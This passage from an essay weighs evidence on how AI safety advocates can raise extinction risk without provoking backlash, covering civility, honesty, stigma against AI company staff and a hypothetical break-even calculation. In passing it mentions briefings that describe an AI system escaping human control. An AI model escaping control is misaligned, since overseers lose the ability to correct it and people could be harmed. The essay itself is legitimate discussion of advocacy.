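These conversations could also be riskier now than they were with people who had no opinion in 2022, because many of today's listeners have taken a side they may want to defend or have heard critics call the advocates doomers and cultists. In early 2025, Field already described the online debate as tribal. A machine-learning researcher who once had a friendly hour-long conversation with Gates might now work for a company whose president funds campaigns against AI regulation, and she might hear the same two arguments as an attack on her employer.

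## What the evidence implies for AI safety advocates

Most of the experiments concerned vaccines, climate change, elections or prejudice, so advocates have to judge how far the results apply to conversations about AI.

### Whether the findings transfer

Advocates who warn an engineer about AI may be asking her to doubt the last ten years of her career, while vaccine advocates ask a parent to accept an injection and climate advocates usually ask a voter to support a policy. Reactance theory predicts more resistance when a freedom matters more, and people care a great deal about their choice of work. *Oneness and Climate Reasoning Bias* (2026) describes a similar theory about politics, that people find criticism of a political identity more threatening the more their sense of self depends on it. The paper notes that researchers have not tested this extensively.

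The vaccine and climate experiments therefore probably understate the risk of backlash among people who build AI. They may overstate it for most other people, since a teacher, for example, can accept that AI is dangerous without giving anything up.

AI has probably been an easier subject than climate change because it has been less partisan. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026), Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, pointed out that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders were on the same side. This advantage may be shrinking because the White House has since joined the attacks on AI safety.

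Advocates also often have nothing specific to ask for, whereas a doctor wants a decision about an injection. Listeners then have less to resist, so they are probably less likely to feel pushed and more likely to do nothing. The effect of friendship is less clear, because people give a friend more benefit of the doubt than a canvasser, but a friend can bring up extinction repeatedly while a canvasser leaves after ten minutes.

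The finding that backlash is rare probably holds for ordinary listeners. Advocates should rely on it less with someone whose job or company would suffer if the advocacy succeeded.

### Asking, explaining and accepting a refusal

Asking "Would you like to hear why I'm worried?" takes almost no effort, but the evidence that it helps is only moderate. Vaccine counsellors in Quebec asked permission and had good results, but these did not come from a randomised trial. In the North Carolina clinics, open conversations did not help. The Quebec sessions are probably more like a dinner conversation than the clinic visits are.

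If the listener says no, the advocate should drop the subject. Asking again makes the listener repeat her refusal, and she may feel more bound by it each time. García Martínez reports that her repeated emails annoyed nobody, but they went to parliamentarians who had not replied, which in a busy office is different from refusing.

There is moderate evidence that people prefer an explanation to an attempt to convert them. Hobbhahn found this with academics, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found it when people imagined talking to a campaigner. It is unknown whether explaining also prevents opposition. Explaining does not mean supplying more facts, since Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive* (2025) reports that bombarding people with facts to prove them wrong was ineffective.

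*How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat*, a 2025 guide to one-to-one conversations, advises advocates to work out what the listener is missing and tell her only what she wants to learn. This seems sensible when the listener is new to the subject. But it also tells them to assume that a smart person who disagrees is unaware of some fact. A researcher with twenty years in machine learning would probably notice and resent that assumption.

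Advocates can get around this by asking a question. In reply to a parliamentarian's claim that company boards would stop any dangerous project, García Martínez suggested asking whether boards always work perfectly. The question is leading, but the listener still gets to answer it, and the advocate may learn something from the answer.

### Civil and accusing language

The best evidence on any of these choices is about hostility. In both Velez and Liu experiments that tested hostile arguments, people became more willing to make sacrifices for the view under attack. Nobody has repeated this with arguments about AI or in a live conversation, but an advocate loses little by staying civil.

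Advocates can leave listeners free to disagree without being vague. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), urges them to say exactly how bad they think the situation is. In a footnote to MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he explains that he means courage about content, not rudeness. His sample remark to a senator begins, "you don't have to agree with me".

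A reader commenting on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* on the forum LessWrong noticed that the examples Soares recommended described the speaker's own view, as in "I don't think humanity should be doing it," while the ones he disliked told listeners what they thought, as in "we can all agree." The reader suggested that the first kind leaves people free to disagree, and a reactance researcher would say much the same.

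### Raising objections and stating a purpose

The evidence that advocates should raise objections to their own case is weak. The Harvard audience became more worried even though it heard objections, but there was no comparison audience that didn't hear them. *Women, liberals, and the intellectually humble tend to write more persuasive political arguments* (Dolan, 2023) describes research in which intellectually humble people wrote more persuasive arguments, but this is a correlation, and humble people may differ in other ways.

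Advocates should raise the best objection to their own claim because listeners need it to judge the claim. A second reason is more speculative. People can become more certain of a view when they feel they have defeated a strong argument, and listeners may feel this less if the advocate raises the objection first.

Stating a purpose openly carries a measurable persuasion penalty. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not test a campaign that was presented as informative but secretly meant to persuade. The leak of the Nevada nuclear industry's plans suggests that people dislike discovering a hidden purpose, though this is one messy case. An advocate could say, "I'd like you to worry about this too, but tell me where you think I'm wrong." If the listener already knows that the advocate works on AI safety, this reveals little new.

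### Audiences and people who have taken a side

There is only weak evidence that sceptics defend their views more stubbornly in front of an audience. But talking privately is usually easy, and it lets a sceptic change her mind without embarrassment. The conversation need not be secret, and an advocate who would be ashamed of a recording of it should change what he says.

Someone who has attacked AI safety in public is already an opponent, but an advocate could still make her more active. The only direct evidence for this is the 1971 petition study.

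*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argues that advocates should mostly stop trying to persuade researchers, policymakers and people who argue about AI online. It claims that persuasion works poorly on people who know a subject well, and that a failed first attempt makes the second harder. A commenter replied that machine-learning researchers were changing their minds all the time.

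In the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares, people's estimates of the risk before the event had little to do with how much they already knew about it. Afterwards, people who had known less tended to give higher estimates, though some who already knew the arguments well also became more worried. It seems more sensible to find out what a public critic objects to than to try to win the argument.

### Choosing the messenger

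Experiments provide good evidence that the messenger need not share the listener's race, age or gender. PoliSciData's summary of them suggests that such traits matter less when a conversation makes people think hard about what they are hearing.

Advocates may be slightly more persuasive with people who share their values. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) analysed Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give a "delta" to anyone who changes it. Commenters were more likely to earn a delta if their usual values were closer to the poster's. The effect was small: a commenter whose values were one standard deviation further away had about 8 per cent lower odds. The forum's posters also ask strangers to argue with them, so the result may not hold for people who haven't invited an argument.

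Researchers at Northwestern University suggest that ordinary people have an advantage over politicians and pundits because nobody pays them to push a party's line. By the same logic, a worried friend might do better than an employee of an AI safety group, especially with a listener who has heard that rich donors fund the field.

Naming experts can help a messenger who lacks authority, as it did in García Martínez's briefings. But a listener who resists an expert can become more certain of their original view than one who resists an amateur, so the most famous professor available is not always the safest choice.

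### When to mention extinction

Advocates disagree sharply about whether to start with the worst danger. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends starting with shared values, such as wanting technology to work as intended, and with incidents that have already happened, such as deepfake fraud. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* starts with what AI can do now, then moves to near-term worries and finally to longer-term risks.

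The best argument for this order is that extinction is the conclusion of a chain of reasoning. A listener who hears only the conclusion has good reason to find it absurd, as Hobbhahn's academics did. If she first hears that engineers train AI systems without fully understanding how they work, she may come to worry about extinction on her own.

Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, rejects the strategy of hiding this concern behind milder ones. He gives four reasons:

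1. People notice when someone argues for a concern he regards as secondary, and they trust him less afterwards.
2. Frank conversations about superintelligence have gone better, in his experience, than attempts to talk about something milder.
3. Rules against deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism would not stop companies from building superintelligence.
4. There may be no time to lead people towards the subject over many years.

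Soares's favourite example is a dinner with an elected official. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and their boldest remark was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out and that this could begin within three years. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that when he tells strangers in bars and airports "I think we might all die", they ask to hear more.

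These stories show that frankness can go well, but not that it usually does. Soares reports that some people think officials only tell him what they expect supporters to want to hear. A stranger in a bar might be fascinated for ten minutes and then decide Ladish was a crank.

Soares has somewhat better evidence from asking people to endorse the book. Of about seven national security professionals, five praised it strongly, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. But most of the elected officials and AI workers he asked declined to comment, which is hard to interpret.

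Soares also disagrees with a friend about the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought it was slightly too controversial. Soares thought it was too timid, because a bill that mainly asked for annual reports did not sound like a response to a risk of extinction, and politicians took it for ordinary business regulation. He admits that they each saw the outcome as support for what they already believed.

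Another commenter on Soares's post agreed that advocates should state their concerns plainly, but warned them not to treat a disputed claim as obvious, because a listener might wonder whether the advocate thinks she is an idiot and might not feel able to ask why he believes the claim. Soares replied that he did not want anyone to condescend or to pretend that something was obvious.

The two camps differ less in practice than in their slogans. ControlAI advises a gradual approach with friends, but Andrea Miotti says in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that the group briefs lawmakers "without mincing words". Even in those briefings, García Martínez explains how AI systems work before she describes one escaping control.

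Familiar topics also carry risks. In *Disagreement Spillovers*, Bonomi (2024) ran survey experiments with about 6,500 American adults. Some read an economic argument alone, and others read it together with a stance on a moral issue. Adding the stance lowered support for the economic policy by 13 to 20 percentage points among people who disagreed with the stance, in some cases to below its level before they read anything. It did not raise support among people who agreed.

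ControlAI's guide suggests comparing AI to climate change. If Bonomi's result carries over, this comparison could put off listeners who think climate scientists exaggerate, without helping to persuade the rest. The guide also suggests a comparison with bridges or aircraft, which seems safer.

No experiment has compared the frank and gradual approaches in real conversations. Extinction came last in a ranking of messages, which is weak evidence for waiting to raise it. The signatures ControlAI collected are weak evidence for frankness, since nobody knows how many lawmakers would have signed after a milder briefing.

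### Honesty as a constraint

Some advocates believe they should be honest about their views regardless of what experiments show about backlash. Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour, two critics of AI companies, argue that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive. They accept that an honest advocate may make more opponents and have less influence, but say he should be honest anyway. They also think honesty works better in the long run, because each person who hides a belief makes it harder for others to state it.

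A reader objected that most people would not call an omission a lie, and that campaigning for a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as she doesn't deny preferring $20.

An advocate can take a gradual approach and start with deepfakes if they really do worry him. But if his main worry is extinction and his friend goes home thinking it is deepfakes, he has misled her. She may never think to ask about extinction, so he should tell her that it is what he fears most before the conversation ends, unless she has asked him to stop.

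The same rule applies to exaggerating or understating the risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent should not borrow a colleague's 90 per cent because it sounds more urgent. Someone who believes the danger is large should not describe it as a remote possibility, which Soares thinks does a lot of damage. A commenter on his post added that people are constantly told to worry about some tiny chance of disaster and have learned to ignore such warnings.

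### Whether to stigmatise work at AI companies

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wants advocates to go further than Soares does. In *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working...* (2025), a comment on Soares's post, he argues that advocates should call people who build advanced AI evil and ostracise them, including those who work on safety inside the companies. He would accept them back if they resigned, told the public what they had seen and joined the fight against superintelligence.

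Miller's best argument is that if advocates say a company may kill everyone and then go to its employees' parties, outsiders may conclude that the advocates don't mean it. He says that people judge other people rather than abstract forces, and that a parent who believed someone was endangering her children would not stay friendly with that person. He adds that movements against slavery and landmines relied on moral condemnation, and that police won't enforce a law they don't think is righteous.

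One commenter was willing to tell an engineer "The work you're doing is evil", but not to call her evil, because that would make it harder for her to change her mind gradually. Distinguishing the work from the person is fair, but it may not prevent backlash. Velez and Liu tested hostile arguments that mostly attacked what people had said, and those people still became more willing to make sacrifices.

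Another commenter warned of a "moral duel", in which onlookers must decide whether the accused or the accuser is the bad person. A small movement tends to lose such contests, as militant vegans do when they call meat-eaters murderers. Miller answered that most people already worry about AI, so its developers are the minority. Another reader added that most people eat meat but do not build AI, so they would not feel accused.

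Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI and was one of the people Miller wanted to stigmatise, joined the discussion. He doubted that stigmatising them would work, and said that it did not make him want to talk to people who held such views. By then others in the discussion had brought up the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, and the Holocaust had killed much of Barak's extended family. He reacted with avoidance rather than organised opposition. He was still willing to talk with people who disagreed with him, and had ordered Soares's book.

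Miller could reply that he wasn't trying to persuade Barak. Stigma might work by discouraging students from applying to AI companies or by making voters angrier, and none of the experiments on conversation measured either effect. He also says that a decade of polite discussion has failed to slow the companies down. That may be true, but it doesn't show that insults would have worked better.

Blanket stigma would also affect people whom advocates need. *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, a careers article, argues that some of these jobs could reduce the risk of catastrophe while others could do substantial harm. Jacob Coxon's warning drew so much attention partly because he had worked at Anthropic. Nobody knows whether more stigma would lead more employees to resign as he did or to unite in defense of their companies.

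Harsh language also gives opponents something to quote. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, another executive at the company blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Calling an AI engineer evil in a private conversation with her is a poor choice. If she asks an advocate whether he thinks her job is wrong, and he does, he should say so and explain why.

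### A break-even calculation

The more harm each opponent does, the fewer opponents an advocate can create before the advocacy does more harm than good. The following figures are hypothetical.

Let *p* be the share of listeners who take helpful action because of a conversation, and *q* the share who become committed opponents because of it. Let *b* be the good that one supporter does, and *h* the harm that one opponent does. The average net benefit of a conversation is

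*p* × *b* − *q* × *h*.

Conversations break even when *h*/*b* equals *p*/*q*. With *p* at 15 per cent and *q* at 3.7 per cent, that happens when an opponent does about four times as much harm as a supporter does good (0.15 / 0.037 = 4.05).

The 15 per cent is the share of researchers who reported a new action in Gates's follow-up, although not every action need have been helpful, and some people might have taken theirs anyway. The 3.7 per cent is an assumption. It is the upper limit that the rule of three would give (3/82) if Gates had checked on all 82 researchers who replied and found no committed opponents. But Gates did not check, so the true figure could be higher, or it could be close to zero. Different assumptions change the answer a great deal:

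| Take helpful action | Become opponents | Break-even ratio of harm to good |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.7% | 4 |
| 15% | 0.5% | 30 |
| 5% | 3.7% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 10 |

A ratio of four is less reassuring than it looks, because a new action at work might be only reading a few papers. A committed opponent acts repeatedly and could easily outweigh four people who only read papers.

Wealth or power does not change the break-even ratio if it multiplies the help and the harm equally. But an investor in AI companies has more to lose from regulation than most people, so the odds are probably worse. If she has a 5 per cent chance of helping and a 10 per cent chance of becoming an opponent, the break-even ratio falls to 0.5, and the conversation is worth having only if the harm from her opposition would be less than half the good from her support.

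Her influence also makes a mistake much more harmful. Suppose an opponent does twice as much harm as a supporter does good, and the investor's actions count a thousand times as much as an ordinary person's. Let one unit be the good done by one ordinary supporter. With the original percentages, 100 conversations with ordinary people produce an expected net benefit of 7.6 units (100 × (0.15 − 2 × 0.037)). The conversation with the investor has an expected loss of 150 units (1,000 × (0.05 − 2 × 0.10)), about twenty times that benefit.

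Whether the expected result is a gain or a loss depends on the odds. If a friend made the same case, and the investor then had a 10 per cent chance of helping and a 1 per cent chance of becoming an opponent, the expected result would be a gain of 80 units. An advocate who meets someone like her should find out what she already thinks, and consider whether someone she trusts could talk to her instead. The odds may be worst with people who would have been opponents anyway, as Churchill probably was before he met Bohr. The advocate has less to lose with them than the calculation implies.

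Advocacy to powerful people can backfire even when they agree. *Effective Persuasion for AI Alignment Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that people with power respond poorly to analytic arguments about runaway AI and better to arguments about power and influence. That may be true, but such arguments could also lead an investor to fund an AI company of her own, as Musk did after Hassabis warned him. The calculation would still count her as a success, because she would be among the 5 per cent who acted on the warning.
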